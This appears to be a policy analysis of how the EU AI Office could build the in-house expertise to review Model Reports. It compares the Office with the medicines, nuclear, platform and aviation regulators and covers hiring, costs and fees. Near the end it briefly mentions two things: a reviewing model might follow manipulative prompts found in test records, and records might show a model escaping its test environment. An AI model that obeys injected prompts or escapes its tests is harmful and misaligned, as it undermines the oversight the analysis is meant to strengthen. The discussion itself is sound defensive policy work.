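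Companies provide most of the European Medicines Agency's money. Its *Annual activity report 2025* (2026) puts the agency's budget at €600 million, of which 91.4% came from evaluating medicines and related work and 8.3% from the EU budget. The agency had filled 99.6% of the posts in its staffing plan.

Even so, the network is under strain. A statement on the agency's annual report, quoted in PharmTech (2026), mentions "shared pressures on resources, expertise and capacity". A steady income lets regulators compete for experts, but training new ones takes years. The network's training centre advertised 121 events in 2025.

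The European Medicines Agency is still piloting more systematic use of the raw data from clinical trials. European medicines assessment has mostly been closer to a desk review of the developer's results than to a re-analysis of its data. This has been workable partly because clinical trials follow settled rules. A company normally has to fix its main measure of success before the trial starts, and inspectors can visit the hospitals that took part. AI developers have no comparable rules for testing a model, so a desk review of their results is less reliable, and the AI Office needs the raw records more than the medicines agency does.

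Medicines assessors also have more time. EU law allows them up to 210 days, not counting pauses while the company answers questions, and in 2025 those pauses averaged 159 days. An assessment can take about a year, and the company cannot sell the medicine until it ends. An AI developer that releases three models a year would replace the first well before such a review ended.

The AI Office could still use two lead assessors by giving the same Model Report to one of its own teams and one outside team, and having them compare findings before it replies to the developer. This would cost more per report, so it would make sense only for the few models that worry the Office most. Copying the payments is more important, because a national institute that can count on paid work every year can afford to hire people for it.

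### Nuclear safety: inspectors who read safety cases

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) does the work most similar to what the AI Office now faces. Operators of nuclear sites write safety cases, and ONR's own specialist inspectors assess them against its published principles. The inspectors have backgrounds in fields such as structural engineering, reactor physics and human behaviour.

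According to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) had an average of 658 staff that year. The nuclear industry paid £98.5 million (93%) of its £105.5 million income, mostly through charges that recover the cost of regulation. ONR spent £76.5 million on staff, about 12 times the £6.2 million it spent on outside research and technical support. It had budgeted £8 million for technical support but spent only £3.6 million, partly because programmes moved more slowly than planned and partly because its own staff did some of the work.

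Like UK AISI, ONR uses contractors to supplement its own specialists, so it may be able to manage without a contractor that is late or too expensive. The AI Office relies more on contractors and may not be able to do so.

Such a workforce is expensive. The median ONR employee, including administrative staff, earned £87,184 in pay and benefits in 2025/26. ONR also runs targeted schemes to retain people with rare skills. It still reports a skills shortage across the nuclear sector, and lists the loss of critical knowledge among its strategic risks because it has no central place to store what its staff learn. If British inspectors still find it hard to preserve what they know after decades of reading nuclear safety cases, a unit of 38 people that has already lost some of its first specialists should start recording what its staff learn now.

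ONR also directs its effort by placing each site under routine, enhanced or significantly enhanced attention, and it says publicly when it changes the level. In 2025/26 it moved the Devonport naval dockyard back to routine attention and put the Hartlepool power station under the highest level. It lowered the level for cybersecurity at Sellafield, a large nuclear waste and fuel site, after checking progress against seven agreed outcomes. The AI Office could do the same with developers without hiring anyone. A developer would know what it had to fix to get less scrutiny, and the Office would have to explain why it watched some companies more closely than others.

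It is hard to say how much ONR's expertise contributes to safety. ONR's *Satisfactory performance in UK nuclear industry, reports regulator* (2025) reports that most inspections in 2024/25 confirmed good compliance. The number of significant events fell slightly, but incidents overall rose by 16%, which can mean either worse safety or better reporting. These are the regulator's own figures, and they don't show how many errors its inspectors find in safety cases.

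An AI regulator could not expect the same results from hiring 658 people, because nuclear inspectors work with engineering standards developed over decades and with records of how often pumps, valves and welds fail. Reactors also change slowly. ONR assesses a new design in several steps over years, and an inspector can spend much of a career on one type of reactor. An AI specialist's knowledge of how to elicit a model's abilities may be out of date within a year, so the AI Office would have to keep its reviewers in regular contact with new models.

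### The Digital Services Act: the Commission's own precedent

DG CONNECT, the department that contains the AI Office, also enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest online platforms. The companies and the law are similar to those the AI Office deals with, since platforms must assess and reduce the risks of their own services. Christoph points out that the Digital Services Act team had more staff than the AI Office and direct experience of enforcing competition law. The team could also turn to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which the Commission opened in Seville within the Joint Research Centre. Its scientists study how platforms' algorithms work, including those that choose what users see.

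| Date | Step under the Digital Services Act |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | The Commission names the first very large platforms and opens the Seville centre |
| August 2023 | The duties of those platforms begin |
| December 2023 | First formal proceedings, against X |
| August 2024 | First binding commitments, from TikTok on a rewards scheme |
| December 2025 | First fine, €120 million, against X |

The technical centre was open four months before the first duties applied, whereas the AI Office's lead scientific adviser started a year after developers' duties began.

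Expert support did not make enforcement fast. The case against X took two years from the opening of proceedings to the fine, which covered some of the simpler issues, such as a misleading verification badge and a poor archive of advertisements. An official can find faults in an archive by trying to use it. The Commission left open the harder question of whether X had done enough to limit the spread of illegal content, which is more like judging whether a safety case is adequate.

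At the same pace, the AI Office would impose its first fine around December 2028, more than two years after its powers began. Much of that time would go to legal steps that more engineers would not shorten, such as giving the company access to the file and a chance to reply. TikTok's commitments took less than four months because the company agreed to withdraw the scheme. For a model that will be out of date within a year, a quick settlement may therefore do more good than a fine, if the Office has people who can tell whether the promised change will work.

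### How platforms pay for their supervision

The platforms pay an annual fee to cover the Commission's costs. Insurance Journal (2025) gives the rate for Meta and TikTok as 0.05% of worldwide net income, but the Digital Services Act sets that figure as a maximum. Below the maximum, the fee depends on how many people use each service, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025) reports that Meta expected to pay about €11 million for 2024. That is more than the AI Office's entire €9.33 million safety tender.

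Meta and TikTok challenged the supervisory fee, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set their payments for 2023. The services affected were Facebook, Instagram and TikTok (De la Vega, 2025, *General Court annuls implementing decisions determining the supervisory fee*).

The Commission lost on a point of procedure, but the judges found nothing wrong with the obligation to pay. The Commission had set out part of its method in the decisions addressed to each company, when it should have used a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the Parliament and the member states can block. The Star's *Meta, TikTok win challenge against EU tech fees, forcing regulators to recalculate* (2025) reports that the court gave the Commission 12 months to correct this and did not make it repay the money in the meantime.

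The medicines agency and ONR can tie much of what they charge to specific work, such as an application or an inspection. The platform fee is an annual levy, so it also suits a regulator that does not license anything. But it depends on profit, so a company that makes a loss can end up paying nothing, however much supervision it needs. That would matter for AI developers, which can make losses for years while they build the most capable models.

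### Aviation: when the regulator no longer understands the product

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers do much of the checking themselves. Under a formal delegation system, Boeing employees approved parts of their own company's aircraft on the agency's behalf. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, according to AVweb's *Review Panel*. In both crashes, software called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down.

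The FAA then asked experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) concluded that the FAA office overseeing Boeing lacked resources, which may have left too few specialists on the project. Some of the office's engineers had limited experience of key technical aspects of the aircraft. The FAA also had very few experts in human factors, the study of how people and machines work together, although the safety of MCAS depended on how pilots would react to it.

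The details closely resemble the problems of reviewing a Model Report. MCAS began as a fairly mild system for high-speed turns. Boeing later adapted it for low speeds and made it much more aggressive, but did not update all the safety documents. None of the documents sent to the FAA contained an evaluation of MCAS as a complete system. The material was also so extensive and fragmented that the reviewers found it difficult to judge whether Boeing had fully shown compliance. The FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's planned checks were adequate.

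The rules for modified aircraft made this worse. Boeing had to reassess only the parts of the 737 it had changed and the areas those changes affected. The reviewers found that the FAA had followed this procedure and that it worked for assessing individual changes but not their combined effect. The Code of Practice creates a similar risk by letting a developer argue that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one. Each change from one model to the next may look harmless, but the last model may still be very different from the one the developer fully assessed.

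Most aviation authorities use delegation, and the reviewers thought its extent does not in itself endanger safety if the regulator stays closely involved. They noted that only one passenger had died in a US airline accident in more than ten years. But they found signs that Boeing employees had come under undue pressure while acting for the FAA. With more specialists of its own, the FAA would have had a better chance of noticing that pressure or catching any mistakes it caused.

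The AI Office depends on the companies it supervises even more than the FAA did. The FAA had to certify the aircraft and could keep any part of that work for itself, whereas AI developers run their own tests and decide when to release their models. Investigators can also usually establish why an aircraft crashed, but if a model helps someone plan an attack, nobody may ever trace the harm to a weak test. The AI Office therefore cannot count on accidents to reveal which safety cases were wrong.

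The reviewers recommended that the FAA employ enough experienced engineers that it never has to delegate a check for lack of them. The AI Office could easily face the same problem. If a unit is strong in cybersecurity but short of biologists, its staff will be tempted to examine the cyber section of a Model Report closely and accept the biological section on trust, even when the biological risk is greater.

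## Building expertise inside the AI Office

The AI Office could close such gaps by hiring specialists, and most of its critics want it to hire many more. Contractors, Panel members and foreign institutes can already do some of the work, so the case for hiring depends on what only the Office's own staff can do.

### The case for in-house experts

Supporters claim that in-house experts would be more independent than outsiders, remember more, act faster and get better work out of contractors.

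Officials don't sell tests to developers, so they avoid a conflict of interest that many outside evaluators have. But they may hope to work for a developer later. EU staff must report any new job they take within two years of leaving, and their institution can forbid it if it conflicts with the institution's interests. A strict ban on such moves would put off many of the people the Office most wants, because they expect to return to industry. Officials also face political pressure that a contractor might escape. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* quotes the Irish MEP Michael McNamara, who warns that Washington may treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests. The Office's engineers work for the Commission, which also negotiates with Washington over trade.

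Staff's memory of past reviews matters because the Code lets developers justify a new model by comparing it with an old one. Someone who reviewed the old model's report will remember which of its tests were weak. But if 15% of staff leave each year, only about half of today's team will still be there in four years (0.85⁴ ≈ 0.52). An in-house team therefore also needs good written records, and the Office could require contractors to keep similar records.

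Speed is a stronger reason to build expertise in-house, because the AI Office would need staff who already know a developer's safety case to make an emergency decision about its model. Assigning three people to each of the five leading developers would take 15 staff.

Two or three specialists in each of the Code's four named risks, or about ten people in total, could direct contractors and check their results.

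The need to work quickly and direct contractors therefore justifies about 25 technical staff. The safety unit may already have that many, though not necessarily with the right mix of skills. The case for a much larger unit has to rest on how many reports need a thorough review and how many models need a new test.

### The case against

The most serious objection is that there are too few experts. Siddhi Pal of the European think tank Interface told Transformer that the pool of AI talent with European nationality is very small. The people most in demand often move to the United States, or prefer London, Paris or Amsterdam to Brussels. If the Office hired five testers from the organisations in France's INESIA network, the EU as a whole would gain no expertise.

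Hiring Europeans who now work in London or San Francisco adds to the EU's expertise. The Office might attract more of them if they didn't have to live in Brussels. The Commission already employs scientists in Seville, so it could also base a small testing team outside Brussels.

A second team would also repeat some of UK AISI's work. This is partly an advantage for test results, because a finding is more credible if two teams reach it by different methods. Building the same software twice would be wasteful, but UK AISI already gives its main platform away.

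Technical skills also go out of date quickly. The Commission can replace a contractor whose methods have fallen behind, but a permanent official may stay for 30 years. Regularly testing recent open models would keep staff up to date, but if 25 technical staff each spent one day a week on it, the unit would lose the equivalent of five full-time reviewers.

Cost is the weakest objection to hiring more specialists. At €150,000 each per year, 120 more would cost €18 million a year, about a quarter of UK AISI's annual budget. Computing power and secure facilities would cost extra.

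### Why hiring is hard, and what the Commission could change

The EU's Staff Regulations and the rules for temporary and contract staff set most of the employment terms. Only the Parliament and the member states can change these rules, on a proposal from the Commission. According to The Brussels Times' *EU institutions need to improve workforce management, says new report*, the European Court of Auditors considers the EU's employment framework flexible but found that the institutions still struggle to attract certain specialists. The Commission could use more of that flexibility for the AI Office.

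| Obstacle | What the Commission can do now | What would need new law |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Offer better grades; negotiate pay individually with a few special advisers | A technical allowance like UK AISI's |
| Time limits on contracts | Create permanent posts; relax its own seven-year rule | Contracts of more than six years for contract agents |
| Citizenship | Make individual exceptions | General access for non-EU citizens |
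| Slow selection | Assess applications for temporary and contract posts as they arrive | Permanent posts without a competition |
| Pressure for national balance | Choose the strongest candidate | Nothing |

The law sets a salary for each grade, so the Commission cannot simply add an allowance for people who could earn far more elsewhere. McNamara told Transformer that the salaries would be good in almost any other sector but cannot compete in AI. The roughly 40 posts planned for 2027 are for contract agents, who usually earn less than temporary agents doing similar work. The Commission could advertise temporary agent posts for people who examine the most capable models. In August 2026 it advertised one such post, at grades AD5 to AD7, in the team reviewing its own administration.

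A contract agent in a Commission department can stay for at most six years. A temporary agent of the usual kind gets up to four years, with one extension of up to two. The Commission's own rules also limit the total time on such contracts to seven years in any twelve-year period.

According to Transformer, the Office recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024. If it hired them as contract agents, they will have to leave around the end of 2030 unless they get another kind of post. The Office could then lose some of its most experienced reviewers in 2030, the year by which campaigners want it to have 160 staff. It can avoid this by holding competitions for permanent AI specialists. Permanent posts would suit people who follow one developer for years, while six-year contracts may suit testers, whose skills go out of date fastest.

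The hiring authority can make exceptions to the EU citizenship rule, so the Commission could already hire a British biologist if it were willing to defend the decision.

The AI Office could lose good candidates because selection is slow. Candidates for the 2027 posts could wait four to fifteen months after the application deadline to start. If a good candidate has a 10% chance each month of accepting another job, only about half will still be available after six months (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53).

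András Baneth, an expert on EU staffing, told Transformer that he doubted there was a fixed rule on national balance but suspected an unspoken political wish for diversity. Under the law, staff should be recruited from as many member states as possible, but posts may not be reserved for one nationality. Dividing a unit of 38 people equally among 27 countries would give each country one or two posts, which would make it harder to choose specialists such as virologists for their expertise. But the auditors list geographical imbalance among the EU civil service's problems, so the pressure for national balance will probably continue.

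The EU seems unlikely to change its law on staff pay soon. GRASPE's *Reflection Group on the Future of the European Civil Service* (2026), written by a group of EU staff, reported in January that reform of the Staff Regulations was not on the agenda, though the group feared that tight budgets could eventually force it. The reforms of 2004 and 2014 made conditions less generous for new recruits, so reopening the regulations to raise pay for AI specialists could lower it for everyone else.

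### Does the October 2026 report help?

In October 2026 a group of outside advisers made nine recommendations for reforming the European Commission. The group was chaired by Catherine Day, the Commission's former secretary-general. Infobae's *Reducir agencias, abrir a externos altos cargos y más IA* (2026) reports that one recommendation would open some senior management posts to outside candidates. The Commission could do this without new legislation. This change might have widened the search for a head of the AI Safety unit, but it would do little to help recruit the testers and biologists who would work below that level.

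Another recommendation could increase the competition for staff. EconoTimes' *EU Advisers Urge Commission to Build AI Roles and Sandboxes* (2026) reports that the group wants a Chief AI Officer for the whole Commission and an AI officer in every department. These officers would introduce AI tools into the administration, not test dangerous models. The two jobs require only partly the same skills, but dozens of departments would be looking for technical recruits at the same time as the AI Office.

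The report found that the Commission's culture penalises failed experiments more than inaction. A testing team has to run many tests that reveal nothing or don't work, and its managers must not treat those as wasted money.

None of this is a plan to hire specialists. Day said that her group was not calling for immediate reforms and would leave the concrete decisions to the next Commission. Piotr Serafin, the commissioner for budget and administration, has until the end of 2026 to present the wider review's final recommendations, according to the European Commission. He could still propose a separate career path for technical experts. But he has linked major structural decisions to the next long-term EU budget and does not expect them until negotiations on that budget end, according to UA.News' *Advisers submit recommendations to European Commission on sweeping reform*.

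### How many people?

The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph reports that it did so because the planned staff and budget looked inadequate for the enforcement work ahead. In 2026 eight think tanks and dozens of experts repeated the figure in an open letter to the Commission, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), published by the Czech website AI Founders. AI Founders expects a team of 36 to act mainly on complaints, and thinks enforcement would become systematic once the team reached even half the target.

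The safety unit's workload estimate gives some support to that last claim. A unit of 80 people with today's assumed share of technical staff would have about 53 reviewers, who could spend roughly 260 person-months a year on reviews. That is enough for a thorough desk review of all 30 reports, at eight person-months each, and for the 20 updates.

A unit of 160 would have about 105 reviewers. After the same desk reviews, they would have time for around 17 re-tests a year, each taking 15 person-months. The Office would still have to choose which models and risks to test. The target of 160 makes sense if the Office wants to re-test models regularly, but is high if it mainly wants to read reports well.

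In *Getting serious about AI rules*, Voss (2024) based his target of more than 200 staff on comparisons with the British institute and with enforcement of the Digital Services Act. In December 2024 the AI Office had about 85 staff, only around 30 of whom worked on implementing the AI Act, while the British institute already had over 150. Virkkunen had also promised 200 people to enforce the Digital Services Act by the end of 2025, and Voss wanted the same for the AI Act by then.

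That comparison shows what the Commission is willing to staff, but not how many people are needed to supervise models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Voss has since also criticised the Commission's working methods as unsuited to such fast-changing developments. Hiring more staff would not solve that problem if the methods stayed the same.

The targets may also count different people. The open letter's starting figure of 36 matches the safety unit alone. Pour Demain's target might include colleagues in Regulation and Compliance who work on general-purpose models, and Voss explicitly counted both units. The table assumes steady growth from 2027 to 2030 and calculates yearly hires as

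(target − present staff) ÷ 4 + 15% of average staff

| Target for the end of 2030 | Staff in July 2026 | Net growth per year | Hires per year if 15% leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 in the safety unit | 38 | 31 | 45 |
| 160 in both units together | 72 | 22 | 39 |
| 200 in both units together | 72 | 32 | 52 |

Between December 2024 and July 2026, the whole Office grew by about 38 people a year. The safety unit alone would have to grow about four-fifths as fast to reach 160 staff. It will probably start more slowly. If it gets 20 of the posts planned for 2027 and loses seven people, it will end that year with 51 staff and then need about 52 hires a year to reach 160.

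The Office's total headcount can grow without any increase in staff for model supervision. In November 2025, MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported a plan to hire 53 more people to centralise enforcement and run a sandbox. Much of that work concerns AI products, so not all of those hires would count towards a staffing target for model supervision.

Recruiting the specialists looks harder than funding them. At €150,000 each, 160 specialists would cost €24 million a year and 200 would cost €30 million.

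### Would a separate body do better?

Petropoulos and Reddel question whether one organisation should handle innovation, safety and regulation when those aims often conflict. They suggest that if the Commission's rules prevent the AI Office from recruiting outside scientists, it may have to keep only its regulatory work. A "CERN for AI", a European research institution that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen proposed in 2024, could then promote AI. This would give the Office a clearer purpose. But the new institution would develop AI rather than check it, and would compete with the Office for many of the same researchers. Petropoulos and Reddel do not estimate the institution's cost.

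A separate regulatory agency would go further towards the operational independence that Benifei wants for the Office. Agencies can also give indefinite contracts to more of their staff. But they normally use the same pay scales as the Commission, so an agency would have the same trouble competing with industry.

According to Infobae, the EU's 35 decentralised agencies have a combined budget of €3 billion a year and more than 15,000 staff. That is nearly €200,000 per person, so an agency of 160 people would cost about €32 million a year. This is only a rough guide, because some agencies spend much of their budget on projects.

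The political timing is poor, since Day's group wants the EU to consider merging or closing agencies. The Parliament and the member states would also have to amend the AI Act, which gives the enforcement powers to the Commission. Setting up an agency can also be slow. The EU's new anti-money-laundering authority will start supervising financial companies directly in 2028, seven years after the Commission proposed it. If the Commission proposed an AI agency in 2028 and progress was equally slow, the agency would start supervising developers around 2035.

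### Expertise in Europe or in the Office?

On 16 November 2026 the Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group published a joint statement, *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They argue that Europe must be able to evaluate AI independently of its developers and of non-European actors, and that this requires more scientific expertise and testing infrastructure of its own. They would let low-risk uses advance faster, but want stronger tests and human oversight where systems are highly autonomous or a deployment is hard to reverse.

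The EU's months-long wait to test Mythos supports their concern about dependence. But their recommendation is about Europe's capacity, so a strong national institute in Paris could satisfy it just as well as a larger unit in Brussels. Relying on UK AISI is a doubtful alternative, because its own access can depend on the US government.

The Commission also plans to build expertise outside the Office. In July 2026 it announced a call to create an "EU evaluation capacity", covering cybersecurity. It expects this capacity to start work in 2027 and to support the Office by strengthening third-party assessment. *Neural Network* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Stephenson Harwood, says this will give the Commission its own technical means of assessing models. That is probably an overstatement, since "third-party assessment" suggests that an outside organisation will do the tests.

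eWeek's *EU AI Cybersecurity Plan Brings Model Evaluation Into Enterprise Risk Planning* points out that the Commission has not said which models the new body will assess or which benchmarks it will use. How the Office works with that body matters just as much for the Office's own expertise. Its staff will gain the practice they lack if they can spend months there running tests. If they only receive reports, the new body will be one more contractor, in a field where the unit is already strongest.

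### Building up by level of review

The Office could take over the levels of review one at a time and buy the rest from outside. It could start with the level that helps it decide where the others are worth the effort.

| Period | Do in-house | Share | Keep buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Completeness checks and desk reviews for all four risks | Review methods, with UK AISI | Re-testing |
| 2028 | Re-analysis of developers' test records | Work on manipulation, with the Digital Services Act team | Most re-testing |
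| 2029–2030 | A few re-tests a year | Large tests, with national institutes and the new evaluation capacity | Laboratory studies and rare specialities |

The Office should first hire biologists, chemists and safety engineers for desk reviews, because its known strength is in cybersecurity. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns in Dagens PS against spending all supervisory resources on cybersecurity and loss of control because those risks make headlines. The Office can get help with assessing manipulation risks from within its own department. Lena-Maria Böswald of Interface, whose analysis Uuk summarises, recommends that the Office and the Digital Services Act team connect their risk assessments, now that the Commission also supervises ChatGPT as a very large search engine.

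Re-analysis should come next because it uses the Office's main advantage over UK AISI, the legal power to demand a developer's records. It also costs much less than a new test.

The AI Office should expand its in-house re-testing last, since this work needs the most people and its methods change fastest. Even then, the Office should keep buying laboratory studies, as well as advice from specialists it needs only occasionally.

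A rough calculation shows how large such a unit would be by 2030:

- Desk reviews of 30 reports and 20 updates take 260 person-months a year.
- Re-analysing the records for four risks on ten models takes 40, at one person-month per risk.
- Five in-house re-tests take 75.

The total is 375 person-months, which would take 75 technical staff if each has five months a year for reviews. If the share of non-technical staff stays at the level assumed for today, the unit would have about 115 people and cost around €17 million a year. It would have to hire about 30 people a year, compared with 45 a year to reach a staff of 160. The figure for re-analysis is a guess, and the work could take several times as long if records are badly organised.

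The Office should test its reviewers' skills before moving to the next stage of growth, rather than advancing on a yearly schedule. For example, it could plant ten errors in an old Model Report and give it to reviewers who have not seen the original. If they found only three, better training in desk review would be more urgent than another testing team.

### Could AI do some of the reviewing?

AI tools could reduce how many staff are needed, especially for re-analysis. If a developer hands over 10,000 records of test runs and each takes 15 minutes to read, reading them all would take one person 2,500 hours, or about 16 months of work. If a language model flagged 300 of them as suspicious, staff could read those in 75 hours.

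Staff would also have to check for problems the model missed. They could read a random 300 of the other 9,700 records, which would take another 75 hours. If they found no problems, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the unflagged records contained one. The whole review would take about one month instead of 16. But up to 97 records with problems could remain, and one of them might show the tested model breaking out of its test environment.

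The savings on desk reviews would probably be smaller. A language model can compare two documents or list every undefined term, but an experienced person still has to judge whether the developer has overlooked a threat. If tools cut a full review from eight person-months to six, the Office would save 60 person-months a year on 30 reports, which equals the reviewing time of 12 people. Developers can use the same tools to write longer reports, which might cancel some of that saving.

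Most of the best models belong to companies the Office supervises. If it used Claude to review OpenAI's report, it would send one developer's secrets to a competitor's product. If it used Claude to review Anthropic's report, Claude might share the blind spots of the model under review. The supplier could also change or withdraw the model, and the American government might restrict access to it.

Many test records contain prompts that testers wrote to manipulate a language model. The reviewing model would read those prompts and might follow them.

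The Office could avoid some of these risks by running open models on its own computers. Open models lag behind the best closed ones by some months, which matters less for reading documents than for testing the limits of what AI can do. But many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and Mistral, the obvious European choice, is also a company the Office supervises. Comparing answers from two models by different developers would help, though it would miss errors that both models make.

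According to EconoTimes, Day's group says that policy work must stay under human control and that officials must take responsibility for the outputs attributed to them. It also proposes trials in two or three volunteer departments by the end of 2027, with faster procurement for some internal AI tools. DG CONNECT could volunteer and test the tools on old Model Reports with planted errors. It should compare staff who use the tools with staff who don't. It should also keep giving new recruits raw records to read, because people who have only seen a model's summaries may never learn to notice when the model is wrong.

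### Who pays, and when the decisions come

WiredGov's *Dispatch from Brussels* puts the Commission's July 2025 proposal for the EU's next long-term budget, which runs from 2028 to 2034, at €2 trillion, including nearly €410 billion for strategic technologies. A unit of 160 people would cost about €168 million over those seven years, less than one euro in every 10,000 of the proposed budget.

That does not guarantee the Office a place in the negotiations. In November 2026, 59 European entrepreneurs and scientists asked for a dedicated AI budget, according to IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026). Their five demands cover investment, simpler rules and new research institutes, but not supervision. The institutes could eventually train more of the experts the Office needs, but they would also compete with it for those available now.

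The AI Office could still gain posts before 2035 if the current negotiations leave them out, because the Parliament and the member states also agree a budget every year, and the Commission can move posts between departments. The signatories' warning that whatever is left out will not exist before 2035 is therefore too pessimistic for a team this small. But the Office can't plan four years of hiring if it has to ask for the posts each year, as it did for the 38 posts in the 2027 budget.

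A fee on developers would give the AI Office a steadier income, but the AI Act does not provide for one and would have to be amended. If ten developers split the cost of a 160-person unit equally, each would pay €2.4 million, far less than the roughly €11 million Meta expected to pay for platform supervision in 2024.

Unlike the platform fee, a fee on developers should not depend on profit. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic lost $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, mostly because the value of its financing instruments changed. A fee based on net income would have raised nothing, while a fee of 0.05% of revenue would have raised about $8 million. A charge for each Model Report would be simple but would give developers a reason to present a new model as an update to an old one. None of these fees would let the Office pay its staff more than the EU pay scales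 allow.

Article 112 of the AI Act requires the Commission to evaluate, by 2 August 2028, whether the Office has sufficient powers and whether to upgrade it and increase its resources, and to report to the Parliament and the member states. The Commission will be evaluating one of its own departments. The deadline also falls seven months after the new long-term budget begins, so the Commission should publish at least its staffing findings in 2027, while budget negotiators can still use them.

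The Office needs to start recording now how many reports its staff review at each level, how long the reviews take, what errors they find and which tests they want but cannot run. It should also ask departing staff, and candidates who turned down a job, for their reasons. If most of them mention pay, the Commission has grounds to propose new law. If they mention the hiring wait or the six-year contract limit, the Commission can change much of its practice without new law.
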